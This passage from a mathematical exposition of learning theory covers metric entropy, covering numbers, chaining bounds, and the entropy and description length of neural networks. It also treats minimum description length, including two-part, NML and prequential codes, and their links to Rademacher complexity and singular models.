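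*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) improves the dependence on the number of examples $m$ instead. It uses offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large function values from each score. The resulting bounds fall as $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt m$, but they limit how much worse the learned function is than the best one in the class, not the generalisation gap.

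## Metric entropy: the bits needed to name a function approximately

A class of real-valued functions usually has infinite capacity, because two functions count as different even if their outputs differ by only a billionth. However, naming a function to within a tolerance often takes only finitely many bits. Metric entropy, which Andrey Kolmogorov introduced in the 1950s, is the smallest number of bits needed for a given tolerance.

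### Coverings and codes

The definition requires a distance between functions. One choice is the largest difference between their outputs on any input. Another is the root-mean-square difference on the training inputs,

$$\|f-g\|_S=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2},$$

which is never larger. An $\varepsilon$-covering of a class is a set of functions, called centres, such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one centre. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest covering, and the metric entropy is $\log_2N(\varepsilon)$.

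A covering gives a code. Number the centres, and describe each function by the number of a centre within $\varepsilon$ of it. This takes $\log_2N(\varepsilon)$ bits, rounded up. No fixed-length code with the same accuracy is shorter, because a code of $b$ bits can decode to at most $2^b$ functions, and these must themselves form an $\varepsilon$-covering. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, state this the other way round. They fix the number of bits and prove that the smallest possible worst-case error is the smallest radius at which $2^b$ balls cover the class. (They call this radius the metric entropy.)

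Packings give lower bounds on $N(\varepsilon)$. If a class contains $M$ functions that are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, no centre can be within $\varepsilon$ of two of them, so $N(\varepsilon)\ge M$.

### A cube and a family of curves

The possible settings of $k$ parameters between 0 and 1 form a unit cube. If the distance between two settings is the largest difference in any one parameter, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of a centre form a cube of side $2\varepsilon$. When $1/(2\varepsilon)$ is a whole number, $(1/(2\varepsilon))^k$ of these cubes fill the unit cube exactly, and fewer would have too little volume to cover it. The metric entropy is therefore $k\log_2(1/(2\varepsilon))$ bits, or 8 bits per parameter for $\varepsilon=1/512$.

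The number of bits needed depends on the range of the parameters as well as how many there are. At $\varepsilon=1/4$, a single parameter between 0 and $2^{100}$ needs 101 bits, while ten parameters between 0 and 1 need 10 bits in total. Mao and Xu make a similar comparison.

Some function classes cannot be described by a finite list of parameters. One example is the class of functions on $[0,1]$ with $f(0)=0$ that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le|x-y|$. Divide the interval into $1/\varepsilon$ pieces of length $\varepsilon$, and approximate $f$ by a zigzag $g$ that starts at 0 and has slope $+1$ or $-1$ on each piece, chosen so that $g$ moves towards the value of $f$ at the end of the piece. If $f$ and $g$ are within $\varepsilon$ of each other at the start of a piece, then $f$ ends the piece at most $2\varepsilon$ from where $g$ started, so moving $g$ by $\varepsilon$ towards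 that value leaves them within $\varepsilon$ again. Between the endpoints, $f-g$ only rises or only falls, so it also stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

Recording the zigzag takes one bit per piece, so the entropy is at most $1/\varepsilon$ bits. It is at least $1/\varepsilon-1$, because two zigzags with pieces slightly longer than $\varepsilon$ are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart at the end of the first piece where they differ. Describing a curve to within 0.01 takes about 100 bits, and to within 0.001 about 1,000. Halving the error doubles the number of bits, whereas for the cube it adds only $k$ bits. For functions of $n$ variables with $r$ square-integrable derivatives, the entropy is of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{n/r}$, which limits how well a network of a given size can approximate them.

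### How plain capacity returns

Two different functions with values $\pm1$ on a finite set $S$ differ by 2 on at least one input. If distance is the largest difference and $\varepsilon<1$, each centre covers at most one function, so the metric entropy equals the capacity $C(S)$. With the root-mean-square distance, functions that disagree on $j$ of $m$ inputs are $2\sqrt{j/m}$ apart, so the entropy equals the capacity when $\varepsilon<1/\sqrt m$.

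At larger $\varepsilon$ the entropy can be much smaller. The labellings of a million inputs with at most 1,000 minus signs are all within 0.064 of the all-plus labelling. Their metric entropy at $\varepsilon=0.064$ is therefore zero, even though their capacity is about 11,400 bits.

### Dudley's integral

If $N$ functions have a root-mean-square size of at most $r$ on the sample, a version of Massart's lemma bounds their Rademacher complexity by $r\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$. Subtracting one fixed function from every function in a class leaves its complexity unchanged. For the labellings with few minus signs, subtracting the all-plus labelling leaves functions of size at most 0.064, which lowers the bound from 0.126 to 0.008.

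For a class with values between $-1$ and 1, the simplest approach uses a covering at one scale. Replacing a function with a centre within $\varepsilon$ changes its score against the coin tosses by at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$R_S(H)\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon)}{m}}.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the first term but increases the second. Chaining avoids much of this cost by using coverings at the scales $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\dots$ together. Let $h_0=0$, and let $h_k$ be a centre within $2^{-k}$ of $h$. Then

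$$h=(h_1-h_0)+(h_2-h_1)+(h_3-h_2)+\cdots.$$

The link $h_k-h_{k-1}$ has size at most $2^{-k}+2^{-(k-1)}=3\cdot2^{-k}$, and at most $N(2^{-k})^2$ different links occur at level $k$. By Massart's lemma, level $k$ contributes at most $6\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt{\ln N(2^{-k})/m}$. Adding up the levels and comparing the sum with an integral gives the bound that Richard Dudley published in 1967:

$$R_S(H)\le\frac{12}{\sqrt m}\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon.$$

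If the integral is infinite, the chain can stop at a scale $\alpha$, which adds $4\alpha$ to the bound.

Chaining helps because there are few long links, and the links that make fine distinctions are short. For the Lipschitz functions above, the sum over levels gives a bound of about $12/\sqrt m$, while the best single scale gives about $2.1/m^{1/3}$. With a billion examples, the chaining bound is about 0.0004 and the single-scale bound is about 0.002.

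### The missing logarithm for VC classes

For a class with VC dimension $d$, the entropy in root-mean-square distance has a bound that does not depend on the sample size. Suppose we have $M$ labellings of the sample, any two of which disagree on at least a fraction $p$ of the inputs, and we draw $k$ inputs at random. Two given labellings agree on all $k$ with probability at most $(1-p)^k\le e^{-pk}$. When $k=(2\ln M)/p$, this probability is at most $1/M^2$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so some choice of $k$ inputs distinguishes all $M$ labellings.

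The Sauer–Shelah lemma then gives $M\le(ek/d)^d$. Since $k$ depends only on $\ln M$ and $p$, solving for $M$ shows that $\ln M$ is at most of order $d\ln(1/p)$ for small $p$. In terms of distance, $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ is at most of order $d\ln(2/\varepsilon)$. *Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension* (2022) uses this kind of bound to get from VC dimension to covering numbers.

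With a single scale, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/m}$, which gives a bound of order $\sqrt{d\ln(m/d)/m}$. In Dudley's integral, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}$ is large only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and its integral from 0 to 1 is finite, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, without the logarithmic factor.

Chaining improves the rate, but it gives a larger bound for any realistic sample size. With the covering bound that David Haussler proved in 1995, Dudley's integral gives about $27\sqrt{d/m}$, which is 0.84 for $d=1{,}000$ and a million examples. Combining Massart's lemma with the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives 0.126 for the same values. With these constants, chaining gives the smaller bound only when there are more than $10^{150}$ examples per unit of VC dimension.

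### Sudakov's inequality

Entropy also bounds Gaussian complexity from below. Vladimir Sudakov proved that, for some absolute constant $c>0$ and every $\varepsilon$,

$$G_S(H)\ge c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{m}}.$$

To prove it, we pick functions from the class that are more than $\varepsilon$ apart until no more will fit. They form a covering, so there are at least $N(\varepsilon)$ of them. The Gaussian scores of any two differ by a normal random number with standard deviation above $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$. By a comparison similar to Slepian's lemma, the expected maximum of the scores is at least that of $N(\varepsilon)$ independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2m}$. For large $N(\varepsilon)$, the expected maximum of these independent numbers is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)/m}$.

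On a graph of $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ against $\varepsilon$, Dudley's bound is proportional to the whole area under the curve, and Sudakov's bound is proportional to the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it. The two bounds are close when a narrow range of scales accounts for most of the area. If the entropy grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, every scale contributes equally, and the bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. Vershynin (2026), in *Chaining*, describes generic chaining, a refinement that gives optimal upper and lower bounds.

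Sudakov's inequality can also turn a bound on complexity into a bound on entropy. Linear functions with a weight vector of length at most 10, on inputs of length at most 1, have a Gaussian complexity of at most $10/\sqrt m$. Their entropy on the sample is therefore at most of order $100/\varepsilon^2$, however many coordinates or examples there are.

### The best possible learning rate

When the labels are noisy real numbers, entropy can determine how fast any method can learn. Suppose a learner sees the values of an unknown function at $m$ random inputs, with Gaussian noise added. Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron showed that, for many classes, the best achievable worst-case squared error is of order $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ solves

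$$\kappa^2=\frac{\ln N(\kappa)}{m}$$

up to constants. For Lipschitz functions on an interval, $\ln N(\kappa)$ is of order $1/\kappa$, so $\kappa$ is of order $m^{-1/3}$. A million examples determine the function to within roughly 0.01, an accuracy at which naming it takes about 100 bits.

In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) prove that ReLU networks can reach this rate. Their networks have a fixed width, a depth of order $m^{1/6}$ and weights between $-1$ and 1, and the learner picks the one with the smallest training error. An earlier bound based on VC dimension had an extra factor of $(\log m)^6$, which is in the millions for a million examples. Limiting the size of the weights makes the entropy finite, so covering numbers can replace VC dimension in the proof.

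### ReLU networks

For such networks, Ou and Bölcskei find the entropy up to a constant factor. Let the inputs lie in a unit cube, and let the network have one output, $L$ layers, at most $U$ units per layer and weights of absolute value at most $M$, where $M\ge1$. For $\varepsilon<1/2$, the metric entropy is at most a constant times

$$U^2L\left(L\log_2\big(M(U+1)\big)+\log_2\frac1\varepsilon\right),$$

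and at least a smaller constant times the same expression when $U$ and $L$ are both at least 60. The factor $U^2L$ is roughly the number of weights, and the bracket is the number of bits per weight. Depth therefore enters twice, because a deeper network has more weights and each weight needs more bits. Width and weight size affect the bits per weight only logarithmically.

The upper bound comes from rounding every weight. Each layer can amplify an error by a factor of up to $M(U+1)$, so changing all the weights by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $L(U+1)^LM^{L-1}\eta$. For ten layers of width 100 with weights between $-1$ and 1, guaranteeing an output error of at most 0.01 by this argument takes 77 binary places per weight, and each further layer adds about seven.

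For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei show that the networks can compute all piecewise linear functions with about $U^2L$ equally spaced breakpoints and heights up to some limit. Extra layers multiply this limit by a factor exponential in $L$, so the number of distinguishable heights at each breakpoint also grows. The constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 2.8 billion, so the theorem shows how the entropy grows but does not give a useful estimate of its value.

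Mao and Xu examine how the same amplification affects the number of bits needed per parameter. For polynomials and shallow networks, the bits per parameter in their constructions grow only logarithmically with the number of parameters. For the deep networks they study, which approximate smooth functions with unusually few parameters, their argument requires the bits per parameter to grow as the square of the number of parameters, though they note that a better construction might need fewer.

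Ou and Bölcskei also treat three variations:

- **Sparse weights.** If at most $s$ weights are non-zero, $s$ replaces $U^2L$ whenever it is smaller. The upper and lower bounds then differ by up to a logarithmic factor. Recording which weights are non-zero does not change the order of the upper bound.
- **Quantised weights.** If each weight has $q$ binary digits, the bits per weight are of the order of $q$ or the bracket above, whichever is smaller. For ten layers of width 100 and 16-digit weights, the bracket is at least 66, so $q$ is smaller at every $\varepsilon$. The entropy then no longer depends on $\varepsilon$, as with plain capacity. For large enough networks, the lower bound shows that the entropy is at least a constant fraction of all the stored bits.
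- **Unlimited weights.** The entropy is infinite, because the outputs can be arbitrarily large. If the outputs are cut off at $-1$ and 1, the entropy in root-mean-square distance is at most of order $U^2L^2\log(UL)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Apart from the last factor, this has the same form as the bound $WL\log W$ on the VC dimension.

### Approximate description length

Rounding all the weights is an expensive way to describe a network whose weight matrices are small. Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, use random descriptions instead. In the simplest version, a class of real-valued functions has approximate description length $b$ if, for every $f$ in the class, there is a random function $\hat f$ such that

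- $\hat f(x)$ has mean $f(x)$ and variance at most 1 at every input $x$, and
- $b$ bits are enough to specify each outcome of $\hat f$.

One such description can be wrong by about 1, which may be as large as the outputs themselves. But averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ independent descriptions (rounded up) reduces the variance to $\varepsilon^2$, at a cost of about $b/\varepsilon^2$ bits. The expected squared error on the sample is then at most $\varepsilon^2$, so at least one outcome lies within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. Hence

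$$\log_2N(\varepsilon)\le b\left\lceil\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil.$$

Chaining turns this into a generalisation bound. If the loss is bounded and Lipschitz, the generalisation gap for every function in the class is at most of order $\sqrt{b/m}\,\log m$, plus the usual term for the failure probability. So about $b/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The finite-class bound has the same form, but its $b$ bits must specify the function exactly.

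Linear functions show how much this can save. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and the weight vector $w$ has $n$ coordinates and length at most 10. Daniely and Granot pick one coordinate $i$ at random, with a probability $p_i$ that is higher for larger weights. They record $i$ and the value $w_i/p_i$, which they round randomly to a whole number so that its mean stays correct. Averaging 201 of these sketches brings the variance below 1. The total is 6,030 bits for 1,000 coordinates and 10,050 bits for a million, or about one bit per hundred weights in the larger case.

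These descriptions can be carried through a network layer by layer. Multiplying by a fixed matrix keeps the mean correct and multiplies the standard deviation by at most the matrix's spectral norm. Nonlinear functions are harder because they can make the mean wrong. For example, if $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, then $X^2$ has mean 1, so it is not an unbiased estimate of $0^2$. The product of two independent estimates has the correct mean. Daniely and Granot extend this idea to Taylor series. Their method works for the sigmoid and for a smooth version of the ReLU, $\ln(1+e^x)$, but not for the ReLU itself.

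For networks of fixed depth and width at most $U$, the approximate description length is of order $UR^2$, apart from logarithms, if each weight matrix has bounded spectral norm and is within a Frobenius distance $R$ of a reference matrix chosen in advance. About $UR^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are then enough, whereas earlier bounds required about $U^2R^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The reference matrix determines whether this bound improves on counting weights. A typical random initial matrix has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt U$, so $R^2$ is about $U$ when measured from zero, and the bound is of order $U^2$, the number of weights in a layer. $R^2$ is often much smaller than $U$ when measured from the initial weights, and the bound then grows more slowly than the number of weights.

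The logarithms can cancel this gain for networks of ordinary size. For $t$ layers, they include a factor of $(\log_2U)^{t+1}$, which is about 10,000 for three layers of width 1,000. With $R^2=10$, the description length is then around 100 million bits, ignoring constant factors, while the network has at most three million weights.

Daniely and Granot prove a nearly matching lower bound. Networks with one hidden layer and $R\le\sqrt U$ can label some set of order $UR^2/(\log U)^2$ inputs in every possible way, with a margin of at least 1. The main factor $UR^2$ therefore cannot be reduced for that class, although the lower bound is for ReLUs and the upper bound is for smooth activations.

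## Minimum description length

Metric entropy gives the number of bits needed to specify a function to within a chosen tolerance, but it does not determine which tolerance to choose or whether the data justify using a large class instead of a small one. The minimum description length (MDL) principle settles both by also counting the bits needed to describe the data and selecting the explanation with the shortest total description. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen.

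For classification, suppose a sender and a receiver both have the $m$ training inputs. Only the sender has the labels, and the receiver must be able to recover them exactly. Sending them one at a time takes $m$ bits. A shorter message is possible if the labels follow a pattern, but the two must agree on a code before the sender sees the labels. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that, after seeing any data, one can design a code that describes them in a single bit.

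### Two-part codes

In a two-part code, the sender first names a function $h$ and then corrects its mistakes. If naming $h$ takes $L(h)$ bits and $h$ mislabels $r$ of the $m$ examples, the sender can transmit the number $r$ and then the positions of the mistakes, for a total of

$$L(h)+\log_2(m+1)+\log_2\binom mr\ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose a threshold neuron with 20 inputs mislabels 5% of the examples, while the network $A(20,100,1)$ mislabels only 1%. Specifying the neuron's function takes at most 340 bits, and specifying the network's takes 17,608 bits with 8-bit weights. The total lengths are as follows.

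| Description | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels sent one at a time | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Neuron and its mistakes | 3,200 | 29,000 |
| Network and its mistakes | 18,400 | 25,700 |

With 10,000 examples, MDL selects the neuron, although the network makes fewer mistakes. The network becomes the better choice at about 84,000 examples, when the bits saved on encoding mistakes offset its longer description.

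More generally, each hypothesis $h$ can assign a probability $p_h(y)$ to every sequence of labels $y$. A code built from these probabilities describes the labels in $-\log_2p_h(y)$ bits. For a neural network that outputs probabilities, this length is the usual cross-entropy training loss, summed over the examples and measured in bits. The two-part code length is the smallest value of $L(h)-\log_2p_h(y)$ over all hypotheses.

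A weak point of the principle in this form is that it gives no guidance on choosing the code that determines $L(h)$. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* reports that, for many kinds of model, almost any code for hypotheses eventually leads to the true hypothesis, provided the code does not change with the sample size. But the amount of data needed depends on the code.

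### Regret and normalised maximum likelihood

Regret gives a way to compare codes. The regret of a code on labels $y$ is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the hypothesis that turns out to fit $y$ best. For a code with probabilities $q(y)$, this is

$$-\log_2q(y)-\min_{h\in H}\big(-\log_2p_h(y)\big)=\log_2\frac{\max_{h\in H}p_h(y)}{q(y)}.$$

A two-part code that gives $M$ hypotheses names of equal length has a regret of $\log_2M$ bits on every $y$, ignoring rounding.

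No code can have zero regret on every sequence unless all the hypotheses are the same. A code with zero regret would need to give each sequence $y$ the probability $\max_h p_h(y)$, and these values add up to more than 1 when the hypotheses differ. For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the best-fitting bias gives probability 1 to two heads, 1 to two tails, and 1/4 to each mixed sequence, for a total of 2.5.

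Dividing by the total turns these numbers into probabilities, which are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in the example. The result is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987. Its regret is the same on every sequence and equals

$$\mathrm{COMP}(H)=\log_2\sum_y\max_{h\in H}p_h(y),$$

which is $\log_2 2.5\approx1.32$ bits for two tosses. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence is therefore higher.

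MDL can now compare whole classes without an arbitrary code for their members. It chooses the class with the smallest sum of the NML complexity, $\mathrm{COMP}(H)$, and the code length of the data under the class's best-fitting hypothesis. The NML complexity is larger for classes that can fit many different sequences well.

NML complexity counts hypotheses only so far as the data can distinguish them. For $M$ hypotheses, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that the sum inside the logarithm equals $M$ minus the sum, over the hypotheses, of the probability that data from one fit another better. For one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, the sum inside the logarithm is $0.6+0.5=1.1$ and the complexity is 0.14 bits. As the number of tosses grows, the two hypotheses become easier to tell apart and the complexity approaches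 1 bit.

### The cost of a parameter

With a continuous parameter, the number of distinguishable hypotheses keeps growing with the sample size. The frequency of heads in $m$ tosses of a coin can take $m+1$ values, so sending it exactly requires about $\log_2 m$ bits. Chance alone moves this frequency by about $1/\sqrt m$, so the coin's bias can be rounded to that accuracy. Rounding lengthens the description of the data by only a constant number of bits and halves the description of the parameter to about $\frac12\log_2 m$ bits.

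For $k$ parameters, the familiar cost is $\frac k2\log_2m$ bits plus a constant. The more exact formula for NML is

$$\mathrm{COMP}(H)=\frac k2\log_2\frac m{2\pi}+\log_2\int\sqrt{\det I(w)}\,dw+o(1).$$

Here $w$ is the vector of parameters, and the Fisher information matrix $I(w)$ measures how sharply the distribution changes with $w$. For a coin, the integral is $\pi$, which gives 5.3 bits for a thousand tosses.

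The formula requires several conditions:

- The model must behave like an exponential family, a group that includes the coin-toss, normal and Poisson distributions. Grünwald and Roos add that similar results hold for generalised linear models, such as a single neuron that outputs a probability through a sigmoid.
- The integral must be finite.
- The best-fitting parameters must stay away from the edge of the allowed range. A coin that always lands heads violates this condition.
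- The number of parameters must be fixed and much smaller than the number of examples.

Large neural networks fail the last condition, and the formula can then give impossible values. For a million parameters and a million binary labels, $\frac k2\log_2m$ is about 10 million bits. But NML complexity cannot exceed one million bits in this case, because there are only $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labellings and each has probability at most 1.

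### Prequential codes

A prequential (predictive sequential) code sends no parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same model and use it to predict the first label. The sender encodes the label using the predicted probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both update their models in the same way before predicting the next label. A model that quickly learns to predict well gives a short message.

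One prequential code for coin tosses predicts heads with probability $(a+\frac12)/(i+1)$ after $a$ heads in $i$ tosses. On the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, it gives the observed outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 1/6 and 5/8, so the code length is about 4.68 bits. The best fixed bias in hindsight is 3/4, which gives 3.25 bits, so the regret is 1.43 bits. NML has a regret of 1.69 bits on every sequence of four tosses, so the prequential code does better on this sequence, but it does worse on four heads, where its regret is 1.87 bits. Without the extra $\frac12$ in the rule, two heads in a row would give tails a probability of 0, and encoding the third toss would take infinitely many bits.

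With suitable choices, two-part and prequential codes also have a regret of about $\frac k2\log_2m$, although the general proofs for prequential codes show this only on average or for data that come from the model. Prequential codes are much more practical for neural networks because they need only repeated training, whereas a two-part code needs a good way to round and encode millions of weights, and NML needs the best fit to every possible labelling.

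In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define such a code for networks. The sender and receiver share the inputs, the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. They divide the data into blocks, and the sender encodes each block's labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks. The receiver can then train on all the labels and obtain the same final network as the sender. The regret is the difference between the length of the whole message and the code length that this final network gives the labels.

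The receiver is never sent the weights directly but ends up with them anyway, which suggests that the message must contain their description. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this claim for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They show that, on average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces on the given inputs.

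For example, if training involves no randomness, the inputs and labels determine the weights, so specifying the weights takes no more bits on average than specifying the labels. The prequential message specifies the labels, and nearly all of its length counts as regret because the final network encodes the labels in almost zero bits. This result assumes that the sender and receiver share the inputs and training procedure. Someone without them might need a far longer description of the same weights.

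In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalisation error was above 0.9. Some correlation is expected, because every block tests a network on labels it has not yet trained on, so the message length is a sum of losses on new data for networks trained on smaller samples.

### NML complexity and capacity

NML complexity equals capacity when the hypotheses make no allowance for noise. Suppose each function in $H$ gives probability 1 to its own labelling of the inputs $S$ and 0 to every other. Then $\max_hp_h(y)$ is 1 if some function produces the labelling $y$, and 0 otherwise. The sum over $y$ counts the labellings that the class can produce, so

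$$\mathrm{COMP}(H)=\log_2 2^{C(S)}=C(S).$$

This is also the counting formula for the case with no mistaken labels. The NML code gives every achievable labelling a codeword of $C(S)$ bits, up to rounding. It cannot encode any other labelling, so a single wrong label can make the code useless.

Allowing noise fixes this problem and brings in Rademacher complexity. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, note that both quantities measure how well a class can fit random noise. The following inequality, derived here rather than taken from the cited literature, makes the connection explicit for labels that flip at a fixed rate.

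Let the labels be $\pm1$, and suppose each one differs from the function's output with probability $\theta$, where $0<\theta<\frac12$. For a labelling $\sigma$, let

$$Z_\sigma=\max_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ih(x_i)$$

be the score of the best function. The average of $Z_\sigma$ over all labellings is the empirical Rademacher complexity $R_S(H)$. The best function disagrees with $m(1-Z_\sigma)/2$ of the labels, so the largest probability that the class gives to $\sigma$ is

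$$\max_{h\in H}p_h(\sigma)=\big(\theta(1-\theta)\big)^{m/2}\left(\frac{1-\theta}\theta\right)^{mZ_\sigma/2}.$$

Adding this up over all $2^m$ labellings is the same as multiplying its average by $2^m$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Writing $\mathrm{COMP}_\theta$ for the NML complexity at flip rate $\theta$, we get

$$\mathrm{COMP}_\theta\ge m\left[1+\frac12\log_2\big(\theta(1-\theta)\big)+\frac{R_S(H)}2\log_2\frac{1-\theta}\theta\right].$$

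If $H$ shatters $S$, then $Z_\sigma=1$ for every labelling, and the two sides are equal because $Z_\sigma$ is constant. Both equal $m(1+\log_2(1-\theta))$, which approaches $m$, the capacity on $S$, as $\theta$ approaches 0.

The bound depends on the flip rate. For $0<R_S(H)<1$, it is largest at $\theta=(1-R_S(H))/2$, which is also the average error rate of the best function on random labels. In addition, $\mathrm{COMP}_\theta$ is never more than $C(S)$. The largest of several probabilities is at most their sum, and each of the $2^{C(S)}$ achievable labellings contributes a distribution with total probability 1. At this flip rate,

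$$m\big(1-b(\theta)\big)\le\mathrm{COMP}_\theta\le C(S),$$

where $b(\theta)=\theta\log_2\frac1\theta+(1-\theta)\log_2\frac1{1-\theta}$ is the entropy of one biased coin toss.

The functions that switch from $-1$ to $+1$ at a threshold have a Rademacher complexity of 2/3 and a capacity of 2 bits on three points. The best flip rate is 1/6, and the three quantities in the inequality are 1.05, 1.47 and 2 bits.

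The inequality gives a slightly better lower bound on capacity than Massart's lemma. For a Rademacher complexity of 0.5 on a million examples, it gives about 189,000 bits instead of 180,000. When the Rademacher complexity is small, the two bounds are nearly the same, and both can be far below the capacity. For thresholds on a million points, both give about 1.8 bits, but the capacity is 19.9 bits.

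### From losses to probabilities

Grünwald and Mehta extend the connection to other losses and to the error of a learned function on new data. Their first step turns each predictor $f$ into a probability distribution. Let $f^*$ be the predictor in the class with the lowest expected loss, and let $r_f(z)$ be the loss of $f$ on an example $z$ minus that of $f^*$. If $p$ is the true distribution of examples, then

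$$q_f(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{-\eta r_f(z)}}{\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[e^{-\eta r_f(z)}\big]},$$

where $\eta>0$ is a parameter called the learning rate. With classification error as the loss, this multiplies the probability of an example by $e^\eta$ if $f$ is right and $f^*$ is wrong, and by $e^{-\eta}$ in the opposite case. Dividing by the mean makes the total 1 again. The best predictor's distribution is $p$ itself.

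The simplest version of their complexity is the NML complexity of these distributions divided by $\eta$, with natural logarithms. The general version depends on the learning method and on a "luckiness function", a non-negative weight that can favour some data or predictors over others. A method then gets a better guarantee when the data happen to suit the chosen weights. Different weights recover several known kinds of bound:

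- A constant weight gives NML complexity, which does not depend on the observed data.
- Suppose the learner outputs a probability distribution over predictors, called the posterior, instead of a single predictor. Setting the weight to the ratio of a prior, chosen before seeing the data, to this posterior gives a complexity of at most $\mathrm{KL}/\eta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is the average logarithm of the posterior-to-prior ratio. Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds. For a finite class with a uniform prior and a learner that picks a single function, the divergence is $\ln|H|$, as in the finite-class bound.
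- A weight that decreases with the size of a penalty covers methods that minimise training loss plus that penalty, such as the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights.

Their main theorem bounds the annealed excess risk by the excess training loss plus the complexity, divided by $m$. Excess risk is how much worse the learned predictor does on new data than $f^*$. The annealed version, $-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E[e^{-\eta r_f}]$, is never larger than the ordinary one, so bounding the ordinary excess risk also requires some control over how much the excess loss varies.

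A second theorem bounds NML complexity from above by Rademacher complexity, whereas the Jensen argument gives a lower bound. If any two predictors in the class are within a root-mean-square distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, then

$$\mathrm{COMP}_\eta\le6m\,\overline R+m\eta(eL\varepsilon)^2.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and it equals 1 for classification error. $\overline R$ is the Rademacher complexity, defined with absolute values, of the loss differences from a fixed predictor $f_0$ in the class, with examples drawn from $q_{f_0}$. For a wider class, Grünwald and Mehta first divide it into $N$ pieces of diameter at most $\varepsilon$. This adds $(\ln N)/\eta$ to the bound, where $\ln N$ is the metric entropy, to account for choosing a piece. The Rademacher term then covers only the choice within a piece, using the largest complexity of any piece.

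For classes whose covering numbers grow like those of a class with VC dimension $d$, the resulting excess risk of the predictor with the lowest training loss is of order

$$\left(\frac{d\ln(m/d)}m\right)^{1/(2-\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when predictors with small excess risk also have little variation in their excess loss. The bound ranges from the usual square-root rate at $\beta=0$ to a rate close to $d/m$ at $\beta=1$.

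These results describe rates better than they predict actual errors. The full chain of inequalities multiplies the Rademacher term by 18 and assumes bounded losses and independent examples, although the main theorem holds for unbounded losses too. The distributions $q_f$ depend on the unknown $p$, so the complexity generally can't be computed from data alone, but known upper bounds on it, such as those for VC classes, avoid this problem. The best $\eta$ for penalised and Bayesian methods depends on the unknown $\beta$, so Grünwald and Mehta suggest an algorithm that learns $\eta$ from the data.

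### Singular models

The parameter description length of $\frac k2\log_2m$ bits also relies on the assumptions that every small change in the parameters changes the distribution and that different parameter settings give different distributions. Neural networks violate both assumptions. For example, if a hidden neuron has an output weight of 0, its input weights have no effect. Statisticians call such models singular, and a good code can describe them with fewer bits than their parameter count implies.

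*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-part code for singular models. The code gives a distribution a short codeword if many parameter settings produce nearly the same distribution. If a fraction $v$ of the parameter space, by volume, lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, its codeword takes $\log_2(1/v)$ bits. The best tolerance is of order $1/m$, because $m$ examples are too few to reliably distinguish distributions that are closer than that.

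The cost therefore depends on how fast the volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. For small $\varepsilon$, it is proportional to

$$\varepsilon^\lambda\left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\mu-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which Sumio Watanabe introduced to statistical learning theory, and $\mu$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. Using natural logarithms, Urdshals and colleagues prove that their code exceeds the length achievable with the true distribution by

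$$\lambda\ln m-(\mu-1)\ln\ln m$$

plus a term that stays bounded. The proof assumes independent examples, a finite set of possible outcomes with probabilities bounded away from 0, and a true distribution that the model can represent exactly.

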